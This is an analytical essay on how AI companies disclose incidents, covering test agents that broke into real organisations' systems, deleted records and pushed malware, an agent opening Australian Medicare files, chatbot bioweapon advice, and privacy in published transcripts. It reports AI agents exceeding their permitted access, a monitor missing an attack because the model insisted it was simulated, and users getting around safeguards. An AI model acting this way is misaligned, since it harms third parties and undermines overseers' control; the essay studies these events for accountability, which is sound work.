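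- An unreleased research model broke into a third company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic had identified all three incidents by 24 July and sent notices to the three organisations on 27 July. It reached two of them, and neither had noticed the intrusion. It was still trying to reach the third when it published its account on 30 July. It also gave PyPI's staff technical traces of the attack. In public it described the victims only in general terms, such as "a real security company".

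Anthropic promised to release a lightly redacted transcript of the PyPI incident "within the next week". It said it couldn't release the other transcripts yet because it had to protect the affected organisations, but would work to do so "once we are able". Protecting them is a good reason to wait. The models had got in with basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, and anyone who read the full transcripts could have tried those techniques the same day on any victim that hadn't fixed its systems.

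Anthropic released the transcript on 9 September, 41 days after promising it and nearly five weeks after the deadline of 6 August. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company's long post of 31 August, covers its new safeguards and continuing analysis but doesn't mention the missing transcript. *The recent Anthropic security incident* (Hakan, 2026), a journalist's newsletter, gives the transcript's length as 1,022 pages. Careful redaction could easily have taken longer than the promised week, but Anthropic could still have announced the delay in a sentence.

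Anthropic released the transcript along with news of a fourth incident. In August, while collecting material for METR, Anthropic discovered that its first search had missed a set of transcripts. These included a run from January in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems after it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. By 9 September it had notified all the affected parties and published the transcript of one of the seven runs. METR was to have access to the rest for its own investigation. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* points out that METR's 5 November report on Anthropic's use of AI in research is separate from that investigation.

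### What changed during the wait

The basic facts Anthropic gave in July mostly held up, but its explanation did not. The company had judged that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, meaning how well their behaviour matches what their makers intend. It relied heavily on the models' stated belief that they were in a simulation. In September it withdrew that judgement and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based on what Claude said it believed.

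Anthropic's later experiments show why. It gave separate copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from the PyPI run one piece at a time, and the copies classed 79% of the pieces as signs of a real system. During the run itself, the model had clearly done so about 1% of the time. In July, Anthropic had treated the research model's decision to stop as grounds for cautious optimism. But when it replayed that model's run from intermediate points, the model kept attacking in most of the replays.

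Nobody outside Anthropic and its partners could challenge the company's first explanation while the transcripts were secret. This drawback of withholding records would have been smaller if Anthropic had released even the PyPI transcript on time. But Anthropic had warned in July that its account reflected its current understanding, and if it had waited until the explanation was reliable, the public would have learned about the incidents six weeks later.

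In July Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.7 had extracted credentials and gained access to a database containing several hundred rows of production data. In September it added, among other things, that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. The company may have missed the deletion in its hurried first review. If it had noticed, it had no safety reason to leave the deletion out, because knowing that records were deleted doesn't help anyone carry out an attack.

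The July account also omitted the name of the malicious package. PyPI had already removed the package, so attackers had little to gain from the name, but the owners of the 15 systems could have searched their logs for it. Anthropic now believes that all 15 belonged to security vendors that install new packages in isolated environments to inspect them, so the practical harm was probably small.

The withheld name became public on 6 September, when a member of an online group that looks for traces of AI agents posted a document identifying the package. He thought he had written the document roughly a month earlier, and he told Hakan that he had found the package with the help of AI. Hakan checked the claim against PyPI's public download statistics and change log, which date the package to 18 July. Withholding a detail that outsiders can find in public records mainly keeps it from people who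 aren't looking for it.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had a similar incident in July and published its report on 4 August. One of its agents had submitted malicious code to a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* describes extracts from the agent's reasoning in AISI's technical report, including one in which the agent judged that GitHub was probably real. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic each published a fuller analysis on 23 October. Short extracts like these let outsiders question a company's explanation long before it can release a whole transcript.

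### The Medicare files

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August but didn't tell the Australian government until 10 September, 10 to 40 days later. Anthropic had taken three days, including a weekend, to start contacting its victims.

This delay differs from Anthropic's delay in publishing a transcript because OpenAI withheld the fact of the intrusion from the portal's operator, the party that most needed to know. Only the operator could close the gap, work out whose information was in the files and check whether anyone else had opened them. It would have needed its own access logs for that last check, and many organisations delete such logs after a few weeks or months.

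OpenAI could have told the government in a few lines that an agent had opened the files, on what date, and that the company was still investigating. It may have wanted to establish exactly what the agent had seen before raising an alarm. Hugging Face's first notice was just as provisional as such a message would have been, and it was useful because it came early.

A private message to a system's owner doesn't help attackers, so safety is rarely a reason to delay one. But if an intruder may be reading the victim's email, the company should telephone instead, and the police may ask for a short delay while they make an arrest. Neither situation would normally delay the message by weeks.

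### Three separate clocks

The cases suggest that after an incident, a company should set separate deadlines for notifying victims, publishing the facts and releasing the underlying records. The table gives the dates in 2026.

| Incident | Company recognised it | Notice to victims | Public facts | Underlying records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face | 20 July | 20 July | 21 July | Excerpts from 5 August |
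| Anthropic's first three incidents | 24 July | From 27 July | 30 July | One of six transcripts on 9 September |
| Anthropic's fourth incident | After a search in August | By 9 September | 9 September | Access for METR |

The company should meet the first deadline, for notifying victims, within hours or a few days of having good reason to think that its system affected a particular organisation or person. Victims should also get the records that concern them at this stage, even hazardous ones. If an agent has stolen an organisation's passwords, for example, the organisation needs to know which ones, and only it can make that part of the transcript harmless by changing them.

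A company can usually release the public facts within days. It may have to wait a little longer if a description would identify a victim whose systems are still open to attack, but a vaguer description often avoids this. Anthropic was right not to wait for the third organisation to answer. Its account didn't identify that company, and if every victim had to answer first, one that never replied could keep an incident secret indefinitely. The first public account should mark causes as provisional, since a company is most likely to get those wrong.

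The third step, publishing the evidence, can take months without much harm if the first two happen quickly. Delay does harm when a company treats all three steps as one and says nothing about an incident because the transcript isn't ready to publish.

None of these time limits starts until somebody notices the incident. Anthropic had the January transcript for at least six months before it found the intrusion, and the earliest of the first three incidents dated from April. A release policy can't shorten that delay, so companies have to monitor the tests while they run, as Anthropic says it now does.

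### Conditions for releasing each kind of record

Outside software security, there is no standard timetable for releasing records. The table lists proposed conditions for releasing the main kinds of evidence, and what should happen if nobody has made a decision by the set date. Except for the software deadlines, the periods are suggestions.

| Evidence | Condition for release | If the date passes without a decision |
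|---|---|---|
| Details of a software flaw | The maker has fixed it and users have had 30 days to update | Publish 90 days after the private notice |
| Transcript of an attack on an organisation | The organisation has closed the way in, cancelled stolen credentials and checked the redactions | After 90 days, publish the parts that neither identify the victim nor help an attacker |
| Prompt that defeats a model's safeguards | The developer has blocked it, and it no longer works on other widely used models | Keep it secret and review it again in six months |
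| Private conversation | The people in it agree | Keep it secret |
| Trade secret | An expiry date, such as two years after the incident | Publish |
| Toxin instructions, sexual images of children, dangerous model weights | None | Never publish as evidence |

The last column matters because inaction is the most likely outcome. Months after an incident, the engineers who understand the transcript are busy with other work, and releasing it won't advance anyone's career. Publication is a sensible default for a software flaw, because the maker has had a fair chance to repair it, but it would be cruel for a private conversation, because a person who hasn't answered may never have seen the request.

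A victim's consent should carry less weight when the victim is an organisation. The organisation should see the transcript before publication and be able to object to particular passages. It shouldn't have a permanent veto, because it may want to hide weak passwords from its customers rather than from attackers. If it doesn't reply within a reasonable time, the company should publish the transcript without naming it.

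A review can also find that a record has become more dangerous, as the NTSB's pictures of cockpit audio did once amateurs had better tools. Nobody can take back a published file, so the reviewer should check both whether the original flaw still exists and what a reader could do with the file using current AI models.

A company should say that it will never release the evidence in the last row. Promising to release a toxin recipe when it is safe misleads the public, because no fix will make it safe to publish. The facts about the evidence and an outside reviewer's statement on whether the company described it fairly can still be published on the ordinary timetable.

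### Can a condition without a date become permanent secrecy?

Anthropic has promised to release the remaining transcripts "once we are able", but it has given no date and no test that an outsider could apply, so the company decides when that is. The victims may not press for release, because they may prefer that nobody ever reads how an AI model got into their systems. If both parties who know the details benefit from secrecy, "to protect the organisations" could remain a plausible reason for years after those organisations have changed their passwords.

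Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, raised a version of this objection in a letter to Anthropic dated 2 September. The company had assured him that the safeguards on its released products would have prevented all three incidents. He replied that this was "an assertion no one outside Anthropic can evaluate" while the company withheld the logs.

A week later Anthropic published test results that mostly support the assurance. The cyber safeguards on Claude Fable 5, a released model, would have blocked the three incidents. But a monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards would probably have missed the PyPI attack, because Mythos 5 repeatedly claimed that everything was simulated and the monitor also treated it that way. Outsiders can now try their own monitors on that transcript, but they still depend on Anthropic's results for the other six.

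Many of Casar's other questions could be answered without releasing any logs. He asked what period the 141,006 runs covered, whether anyone had warned the company, and whether staff had noticed anything odd before 23 July. The danger of publishing the transcripts is no reason to leave these questions unanswered.

In Anthropic's defense, an open-ended delay doesn't always mean the evidence stays secret. The PyPI transcript came out late but nearly complete, and the September post was much harsher about Anthropic's own models than the July one. A rigid date could also hurt people. If Anthropic had bound itself to publish everything by 6 August, it might have released a guide to the systems of a company it had only just managed to contact.

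But the comparison with software flaws supports the critics. Project Zero's deadline works because the finder is independent of the maker and can publish without the maker's permission. After an AI incident, the developer is often the finder, the party at fault and the only holder of the transcript. If it misses its own deadline, as Anthropic did in August, nobody else can publish the transcript.

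Setting a date to decide whether to release evidence would avoid most of the danger of setting a date to release it. In July Anthropic could have written: "By 28 October we will publish each of the other five transcripts or say what harm we expect publishing it to cause. An outside reviewer will say whether they agree." That would have given the victims 90 days and required the company to justify any further secrecy instead of letting it continue by default. The reviewer could later use a hash commitment to check that nobody had altered the files.

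The reviewer needs the right to publish a disagreement. METR may now publish assessments of incidents at Anthropic without prior approval, apart from limited redactions, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR would be well placed to say whether the remaining transcripts still endanger anyone. But it couldn't release them itself, so a company could still keep a record secret unless a law or contract gave someone else the power to publish it.

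## How can dangerous biological and chemical outputs be reported?

Instructions for making a toxin or a pathogen may never be safe to publish, so the public may always have to rely on somebody's description of them. Scientists faced this problem long before chatbots could give such advice. In three well-known cases, from 2012, 2022 and 2025, they made different decisions about what to withhold and who could still see it.

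### The H5N1 influenza papers

In 2011 two teams altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers commonly use as a model for humans. The natural virus had killed more than half of the few people who caught it, but it didn't spread from person to person. Ron Fouchier's team in the Netherlands sent a paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin-Madison sent one to *Nature*.

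US officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the government on research that could be misused, to review both papers. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, the board voted unanimously in December 2011 against full publication. It recommended that the journals leave out the information needed to repeat the experiments. In its view, the possible benefits, such as vaccines and better monitoring of wild birds for dangerous mutations, didn't justify the risk. The board had no legal power over the journals, as *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* points out, but the US health department agreed with it. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* calls the request unprecedented in scientific research.

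The board didn't want to hide the details from everyone. *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity* describes a plan to give authorised researchers the full papers, and *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* reports that the board's chair didn't want to shut out people with a legitimate need to know. But somebody would have had to decide which scientists in which countries qualified, check who they were and send them the details securely. Ken Berns, a board member, says in *One Study, Two Paths* that no good international mechanism existed for this and "no agency was willing to take it on."

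The lack of a secure channel for sharing the full paper seriously weakened the case for redaction. A laboratory that tests samples from sick poultry would want to know which mutations to look for. A secure channel would let it get that information with little more than some paperwork. Redaction without a channel would keep the information from the laboratory too, and would give no extra protection against attackers. Fouchier had also announced the result at a conference in September 2011, so redaction could hide only the details, not the fact that the experiment had worked.

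Twenty-two scientists and health officials from 11 countries signed a letter calling for full publication after a World Health Organization meeting in Geneva in February 2012. A few days later the US government asked the board to review revised papers that gave more information about how easily the viruses spread. The board reversed itself and recommended publishing both papers in full. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

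The board reversed itself partly because the channel was missing and partly because it had concluded that the research was less dangerous than it had first seemed. Fouchier had added to the alarm by calling his virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". If the journals had quickly printed redacted versions, outside scientists would have had less evidence to correct that impression.

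### A count of toxic molecules

*Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina et al., 2022) is a much simpler example of disclosure. As an experiment, the researchers took a model that normally helps chemists search for medicines and used it to search for poisons instead. In under six hours, it proposed about 40,000 candidate molecules. The researchers published this finding but withheld the molecules.

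The count was enough to make the warning widely known, and the paper became a standard example in debates about AI and chemical weapons. But the model only predicted that the 40,000 candidate molecules would be toxic, and the researchers didn't make any of them. The total also depended on where the researchers set the cutoff for predicted toxicity. Readers who remember only the number may misjudge the danger.

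Withholding the molecules probably stopped fewer people than withholding a tested recipe would have, because a chemist with similar software might produce another list. Readers could still learn from the paper that this was worth trying, which is an idea hazard that redacting the list could not remove. The researchers evidently thought the warning was worth this risk. That was a reasonable judgement in 2022, when few people outside the field had considered the problem.

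### Tiered access to protein designs

Companies that make DNA to order use software to screen for orders that could help a customer produce something dangerous. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) studied whether AI could defeat this software. They used AI to design variants of hazardous proteins on a computer, and the screening software failed to recognise some of the variants. WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* reports that they designed more than 75,000 variants.

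The researchers based their timetable on the one used in software security. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer and one of the researchers, explains in the company's *When AI Meets Biology* that they began the project in late 2023 and kept it confidential for two years. They spent ten months working with outside partners on ways to test and improve the screening software. They published in *Science* in October 2025, after the improvements were in wide use. Some of the data remained dangerous because the improved software still missed a small fraction of the variants.

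Before publication, the researchers consulted government agencies, biosecurity organisations and policy experts, who disagreed. Some wanted everything published so that others could repeat the work and build on it, and others urged restraint. The researchers settled on a system of tiered access run by the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, or IBBIS, a nonprofit based in Geneva. It works as follows:

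1. The researchers sort their data and code into several tiers by how much harm they could do. The lowest contains summaries, the middle ones contain sensitive technical data, and the highest contains the most critical software.
2. An applicant tells IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they want the material for.
3. A committee of biosecurity experts decides whether the applicant is a legitimate scientist doing relevant research.
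4. Successful applicants sign an agreement suited to their request, which includes a promise not to disclose the material.
5. If the risk subsides, the material can be declassified. If IBBIS closes, another trusted organisation takes over.

Microsoft also gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for the system permanently. This matters because a hazardous file may need a custodian for decades, long after the people who wrote it have changed jobs. In 2012, redaction failed partly because no agency would take on the work.

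In its account, Microsoft doesn't explain who decides that a risk has subsided, how often anyone checks, or whether a rejected applicant can appeal. IBBIS is also less independent than an outside guardian should be. It relies on Microsoft's money for this programme, and a follow-up study lists IBBIS among its authors' affiliations. A scientist who suspects that the researchers exaggerated the danger therefore has to ask one of their partners for the evidence. I have no reason to think that IBBIS would refuse a critic, but a committee with some members from outside the project would be more reassuring.

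The follow-up paper, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026), gives a better idea of how much readers can learn without the data. The researchers gave four improved screening tools a harder test. They published the number of designs (5,505) and each tool's results, but again left the supplementary data with IBBIS. Two tools did well unchanged, and newer versions of the other two did better than the originals.

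They also identified the suppliers only by number. This stops attackers from looking up the weakest tool, but DNA companies that want the strongest can't look it up either. The paper warns that choosing a tool is difficult, because one that works well against ordinary threats may do worse against redesigned proteins. Companies that buy these tools should therefore be able to get the suppliers' names privately, even if they have no use for the rest of the data.

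| | H5N1 papers | Toxic molecules | Redesigned proteins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | Everything, after the board had first asked for redaction | The finding, the number of candidates and the time taken | The finding, the general approach and the screening results |
| Withheld | Key experimental details, until 2012 | The molecules | Hazardous data and code |
| Withheld from | Everyone except authorised researchers, whom nobody would select | Readers of the paper | Anyone whom the IBBIS committee has not approved |
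| What followed | The board reversed itself | The paper became a standard warning | Suppliers improved their software, and the researchers used IBBIS again |

An AI company couldn't simply copy the IBBIS system after an incident. Horvitz and his colleagues had two years to prepare, they had created the dangerous material themselves, and they could reduce the danger by improving the screening software. A company that discovers a toxin recipe in a user's conversation has none of these advantages. But it could agree in advance with a body like IBBIS on who would examine such a conversation and where a copy of it would be kept.

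Withholding designs also achieves less if anyone can use the software that produced them. In *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, Carter proposes controlling access to the tools themselves. A company preparing an incident report should therefore consider how easily a reader could reproduce the material when judging how much withholding it would help.

### How journalists reported chatbots' advice

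In April 2026, The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026) described more than a dozen conversations in which chatbots discussed biological weapons with scientists. The newspaper quoted short passages, paraphrased others and withheld the rest. It also showed the transcripts to seven experts in virology and biosecurity.

One of the scientists who described his experience was David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist whom an AI company had hired to test a chatbot before release. He asked the newspaper to withhold the name of the pathogen and other details because he feared inspiring an attack. He also refused to name the chatbot, in this case because he had signed a confidentiality agreement with its maker, so readers can't tell which company's product gave the advice. Relman said that the company had added some safeguards after his tests but that he considered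 them insufficient, which makes it more important to know the company's name.

Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins, one of the experts who read the transcripts, called some of the proposed strategies "remarkably creative and realistic." Another, Jens Kuhn, who once worked in a high-security laboratory, thought that some of the logistical advice could help skilled biologists refine their plans. OpenAI, however, said that one example didn't meaningfully increase anyone's ability to do harm, and Google's own biologists judged that the conversations with its chatbot contained only harmless, publicly available information. The article quotes some of the seven experts but gives no tally of their opinions.

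In July the Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of users had asked ChatGPT about biological weapons and poisons since the previous summer. Some had received instructions that a person with only school biology could follow. OpenAI had suspended the accounts but hadn't told the authorities, and no US law required it to. OpenAI could have contacted the authorities, whereas the H5N1 board had wanted to send the withheld details to people who could use them to protect the public but had no channel for doing so.

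According to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, the Journal also reported that OpenAI rated GPT-5 as high-risk in the summer of 2025 because it could help people with little education create biological hazards. OpenAI lowered the rating that autumn, although employees had continued to find problematic answers. Executives reportedly told staff that the models shouldn't refuse too often, because refusals would obstruct health researchers. These facts are among the most important in the story, and a company could publish all of them without revealing any part of a dangerous answer.

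### How Anthropic described five cases

Developers usually publish warnings about what a model might do, and much less about what users have done with it. *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid* (Nolan, 2025) reports one such warning from July 2025, when OpenAI released an agent that it thought might help novices create biological threats. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* described five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could also support biological weapons. Anthropic believed it was the first private company to publish such evidence about its own products.

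The report paraphrases what the researchers wanted, how they got around Anthropic's restrictions on where people can use Claude, and what kind of help they received, but it includes no transcripts of these conversations. Anthropic says it is withholding the institutions, the countries, and the specific biological agents and techniques. It says the people involved are working scientists whom it doesn't accuse of intending harm, and that identifying them could endanger them.

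Anthropic didn't follow its own rule consistently. It names the virus in the first case and describes the aims of the research in some detail. This may do little harm, since scientists already study the virus openly, but readers can no longer tell what the rule was. If Anthropic withheld the names of agents only where they would identify a laboratory or help an attacker, it would have been better to say so.

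The report is more useful where it assesses how much Claude helped. In the second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Anthropic's safeguards had blocked the most dangerous subjects on its stronger models, so the researcher used weaker ones. Anthropic judged that the weaker models gave mainly clerical help with data analysis and planning, and that this help was of limited benefit. In the third case, a much stronger model drafted a complete grant application in about an hour.

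Readers can use these descriptions to compare the cases, but not to check them. "Clerical" could cover both correcting a table and noticing which result mattered most. Anthropic could have sorted the messages by type of task and published the share of each type, which would have revealed little about the research.

To give some sense of how common such work is, Anthropic also reports finding about 35 separate research efforts in 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions. Most were ordinary civilian science. Without this figure, readers might have assumed that the five cases were either the only ones or typical.

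### Can a reader judge such a claim?

The Journal's claim about school biology is a good test because it is short, alarming and easy to repeat. Readers need to know who made the judgement. The Decoder attributes it to OpenAI's employees, while Herald Business' *AI chatbots found to provide detailed bioweapon instructions* attributes it to outside experts in biology and terrorism. Both groups may have said so, but the difference matters because employees who criticise their employer's product are speaking against the company's interests, while outside experts may know more about weapons but less about how often the chatbot gives such answers.

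The summaries also leave out how many people received usable instructions. "Hundreds" asked and "some" received them, which could mean three people or 200. The summaries also combine poisons with biological weapons, although a poison that could kill one person and a pathogen that could start an epidemic are very different dangers.

The story loses more detail each time someone shortens it. The OECD collects news reports of AI incidents in a public monitor, with summaries written by AI. OECD's *AI Chatbots Provide Detailed Instructions for Biological Weapons, Exposing Safety Failures* (2026) states that chatbots "have been found to provide detailed and accurate instructions", without saying who found this. OECD's *AI Chatbots Provide Instructions for Creating Biological Weapons* (2026), which summarises the earlier New York Times article, doesn't mention that the companies disputed the danger.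 A researcher who counted incidents from this monitor would record as established facts two judgements that the original articles had reported as contested.

Publishing the transcripts would help most readers less than they might expect, because someone without training in microbiology can't tell working instructions from confident nonsense. The companies and the newspaper's experts had both considered the conversations and still disagreed about the danger. The secrecy is therefore mainly a loss to other specialists, who could have judged whether the newspaper's experts were right. A controlled channel like the one at IBBIS could give those specialists access to the transcripts without publishing anything.

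Readers can evaluate the experts who assessed the outputs only if the report states how many experts there were, who chose and paid them, what exactly they had to decide and how far they agreed.

### What a severity grade should measure

Much of the disagreement in the New York Times article arose because people were addressing different questions, not because they disputed whether the chatbots' answers were correct, so they could all be right. Kuhn was thinking of skilled biologists. Gustavo Palacios, a virus expert at Mount Sinai, doubted that an amateur could make a virus from instructions, and compared the task to reassembling a Swiss watch. Google was comparing the answers with what anyone could already find. Alexandra Sanderford of Anthropic distinguished plausible text from what someone would need to act.

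A single grade such as "high risk" hides these differences. The separate grades proposed below would be more informative, but they are not an existing standard.

| What the experts grade | What the company could publish |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | How many answers were correct in every important step, and how many experts agreed |
| Skill needed | The least training a person would need to follow the answer, such as school biology or years of laboratory work |
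| Added help | How much more useful the answer was than an ordinary web search |
| Possible harm | A broad range for the number of people at risk, such as one, dozens or thousands |

The company should grade individual answers separately from the model. OpenAI's rating of GPT-5 concerned what the model might enable across all its uses. A company can't answer a question about a particular incident by citing such a rating, because a model with a low rating can still give one user a usable recipe, and one with a high rating may refuse nearly every dangerous request.

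Measuring "added help" requires a comparison. In the worked example of the chatbot that gave advice about toxic substances, two chemists judged that an untrained person could use six of its 40 answers. The company could also have the chemists judge 40 web pages found by an ordinary search for the same questions, without telling them which texts came from the chatbot. If they judged five of the web pages usable, the chatbot added little. If they judged none usable, the company would find it much harder to argue that the information was already available.

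The chemists may also be too cautious or too relaxed. An expert who calls every answer dangerous will never miss a dangerous one, but their grades are useless. Wittmann and colleagues addressed this problem in their 2026 study of screening software by including 1,036 harmless designs. One supplier's original tool scored poorly because it raised too many false alarms.

They scored the tools with Matthews correlation coefficient, which takes both kinds of mistake into account:

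MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

Here TP is the number of dangerous items correctly flagged, TN the number of harmless items correctly passed, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of dangerous items missed. A perfect score is 1, and a score near 0 is no better than guessing.

A company could use the same formula to test its experts. Suppose it gives each expert 40 sets of instructions, of which 20 work and 20 don't. The first expert judges that 18 of the working sets and 15 of the faulty ones would work, and scores about 0.20. The second judges that 16 of the working sets and two of the faulty ones would work, and scores about 0.70. Although the first expert missed fewer working sets, the second expert's opinion that an answer is usable is far more reliable.

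The test instructions could describe harmless laboratory procedures of similar difficulty to dangerous ones, which technicians can then test. Wittmann and colleagues cite a laboratory study that used benign proteins as a substitute for dangerous ones. It tested AI redesigns of these proteins and found that the AI tools might not be good enough to make a protein that both worked and escaped the improved screening. Results from harmless substitutes are safe to publish, though they can't prove exactly how the dangerous versions would behave.

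Grades can also create an attention hazard. An attacker could use a table of the most accurate answers by model and subject to choose which chatbot to ask. The company should publish the grades as totals and name the affected model after closing the gap. It also has to check older versions. When the New York Times asked Claude about one agricultural threat, the current model refused but suggested switching to an earlier model, which discussed the threat in detail. Anthropic said this was intentional because older models were less likely to provide harmful information.

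### Exaggeration in either direction

Whoever describes secret evidence can make it sound worse or better than it is. An expert who has warned about biological weapons for years may see every transcript as confirmation. A newspaper gains readers from a frightening story. A company may play down a model's answer to avoid blame, or exaggerate the danger to make its models seem powerful and its safeguards necessary.

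Anthropic has reasons both to overstate and to understate how serious the cases are. It concludes that the only safe way to offer advanced biological abilities is through programmes for trusted users, and that providers need to retain some data to detect misuse. Both conclusions support policies it already favours, and serious cases strengthen the argument for them. But it has an interest in showing that Claude gave little real help. It says the cases aren't evidence of an imminent threat made worse by Claude, and this cautious wording suggests that it was trying to be fair. Nobody outside the company can tell from the report whether a neutral expert would have described the cases as more or less serious.

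Press coverage changed the emphasis again. In *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Volz writes that the company disrupted "several potential plots", though he also explains that it couldn't determine whether the research was legitimate. "Plots" implies an intention that Anthropic expressly didn't allege, and "blocked" makes the safeguards sound more effective than they were. In three of the five cases, the safeguards let most or all of the work through, and Anthropic banned the accounts later. The article could therefore leave readers too worried about the scientists and too confident in the company.

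Outside reviewers who read the transcripts can limit such distortions, as the investigators did at OpenAI, but the choice of reviewer matters especially in biology because the specialists often work for the companies. Kevin Esvelt, the MIT scientist who supplied many of the New York Times' transcripts, has been a consultant for both Anthropic and OpenAI, and Relman was under contract when he tested his chatbot. The newspaper is suing OpenAI over copyright, as it told its readers. Their judgements may still be right, but these interests are a reason to use several reviewers whose interests differ.

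A company could choose half of the experts and let its critics choose the other half. All of them would grade the same answers without knowing which side had chosen whom, and the company would publish both sets of grades. If the two halves agreed, readers would have good reason to believe them. If they disagreed only about how much the chatbot added to a web search, the report could say so, and readers would still know that both halves considered the instructions accurate.

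Tests of what people can do with a chatbot's help would be better evidence than opinions about a transcript. The New York Times mentions research, including a study backed by AI companies, in which chatbots helped novices learn some laboratory skills but weren't particularly helpful with the full range of tasks needed to make a virus. Such results are safe to publish, but they go out of date. Anthropic says that its 2025 models were clearly unable to give a sophisticated user meaningful help with dangerous biology, but that it can no longer say this of its current ones. A company that cites a reassuring study after an incident should therefore say which model the participants used.

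The company should also publish any later change to a grade and the reason for it. The H5N1 board changed its assessment within about four months, after seeing more evidence about how the viruses spread. If OpenAI lowered GPT-5's rating because of new test results, it could publish the scores without the questions. Lowering the rating because the model was refusing too many legitimate requests would not mean the model had become less dangerous.

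## How are the people who appear in the evidence protected?

Publishing a private conversation with a chatbot mostly endangers the people in it and the people they talk about, whereas a toxin recipe is dangerous no matter who asked for it. After a death or a crime, though, the conversation may also be the best evidence of what the chatbot did. Lawsuits against OpenAI have turned private conversations into evidence in very different ways. Abuse images raise a harder problem because most people cannot legally look at the evidence at all.

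### Privacy rules that carry over to incident reports

Data-protection law already contains most of the rules an incident report needs. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to limit personal data to what is necessary for their purpose, a rule known as data minimisation. The purpose of an incident report is to answer the public's questions. It may need to give a user's age to explain why a chatbot should have answered her differently, but it will almost never need to name her school.

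The rule applies to collecting data as well as publishing it. A company investigating one dangerous answer needs the conversation that contains it, and perhaps the user's earlier conversations on the same subject, but it seldom needs everything in her account.

A company should also keep people's identities out of its account of the incident. It can give each person a case number, use only those numbers in the account, and have someone else keep the list that links them to names. An engineer can then work out why a safety check failed without learning who the user was. The GDPR calls this pseudonymisation and still treats the result as personal data, because anyone with the list can identify the people involved.

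The company should let only a few named people read the original, on a system that records each visit and prevents copying. It should delete its working copies once nobody needs them.

Several of the best-known chatbot incidents involve a user who died, and the GDPR doesn't protect the dead. But the transcripts also mention many living people, such as a parent, a friend or a teacher, who never used the chatbot and may not know they appear in them. An editor should therefore check a transcript once for each person it mentions, not only for the account holder.

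### Why removing names may not prevent identification

In August 2006 AOL, an internet company, published about 20 million search queries from some 650,000 users for researchers to study. It had replaced the users' names with numbers. Within days Barbaro and Zeller (2006), two New York Times reporters, identified one user in *A Face Is Exposed for AOL Searcher No. 4417749*. They traced the queries to a 62-year-old widow in Georgia, who had searched for services in her town and for people with her surname.

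Conversations with a chatbot can be more revealing than searches because users explain themselves. Suppose a company describes an unnamed 16-year-old girl in a town of 2,500 people. The town may have about 15 girls of that age. If the company adds that her parents separated in March, her classmates will know who she is. Software that masks names and telephone numbers would leave all these details in.

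An employee in San Francisco can't easily judge which details a neighbour would recognise, so someone who knows the community should read the draft. The company can then write "a teenager" instead of "a 16-year-old girl" and leave out the separation unless it matters to the incident. It should omit details or make them vaguer, but it shouldn't invent false ones, because readers would no longer know which parts of the report to believe.

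These protections can't hide a person's identity if the event is famous. After a mass shooting, readers will know whose account the company is describing, so the company can only choose which facts about that account to publish.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people, six of them children, in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, and then died by suicide. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 without telling the police.

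The public learned this from the press. Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* summarises a Wall Street Journal report that about a dozen employees had reviewed the account, and that some wanted to contact the Canadian police but the company's leaders decided against it. Edelson is a law firm that has sued OpenAI on behalf of another family, so it isn't neutral. But OpenAI confirmed the ban, and Q107's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity flagged internally 7 months before tragedy* reports that the company also confirmed it had considered a referral to the police. OpenAI contacted the police after the attack.

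O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, gave a fuller account in a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February. An automated system had detected the account, but the staff who reviewed it did not identify "credible and imminent planning", the threshold for a referral. She disclosed that the shooter had used a second account, which OpenAI found only after the shooter's name became public. She admitted that the company would have reported the first account under its newer rules.

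O'Leary didn't quote or describe any conversations, so her letter shows how much a company can explain about its own conduct without exposing what a user wrote. Without compromising anyone's privacy, she could also have said how many employees had reviewed the account and whether they had disagreed. But nobody could judge from the letter whether the decision was reasonable, because that depended on what the conversations contained.

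In September the American magazine Mother Jones published some of the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) reports that the magazine's journalist had learned that the chatbot taught the shooter how to get around its safeguards, and that the journalist was still seeking answers from OpenAI.

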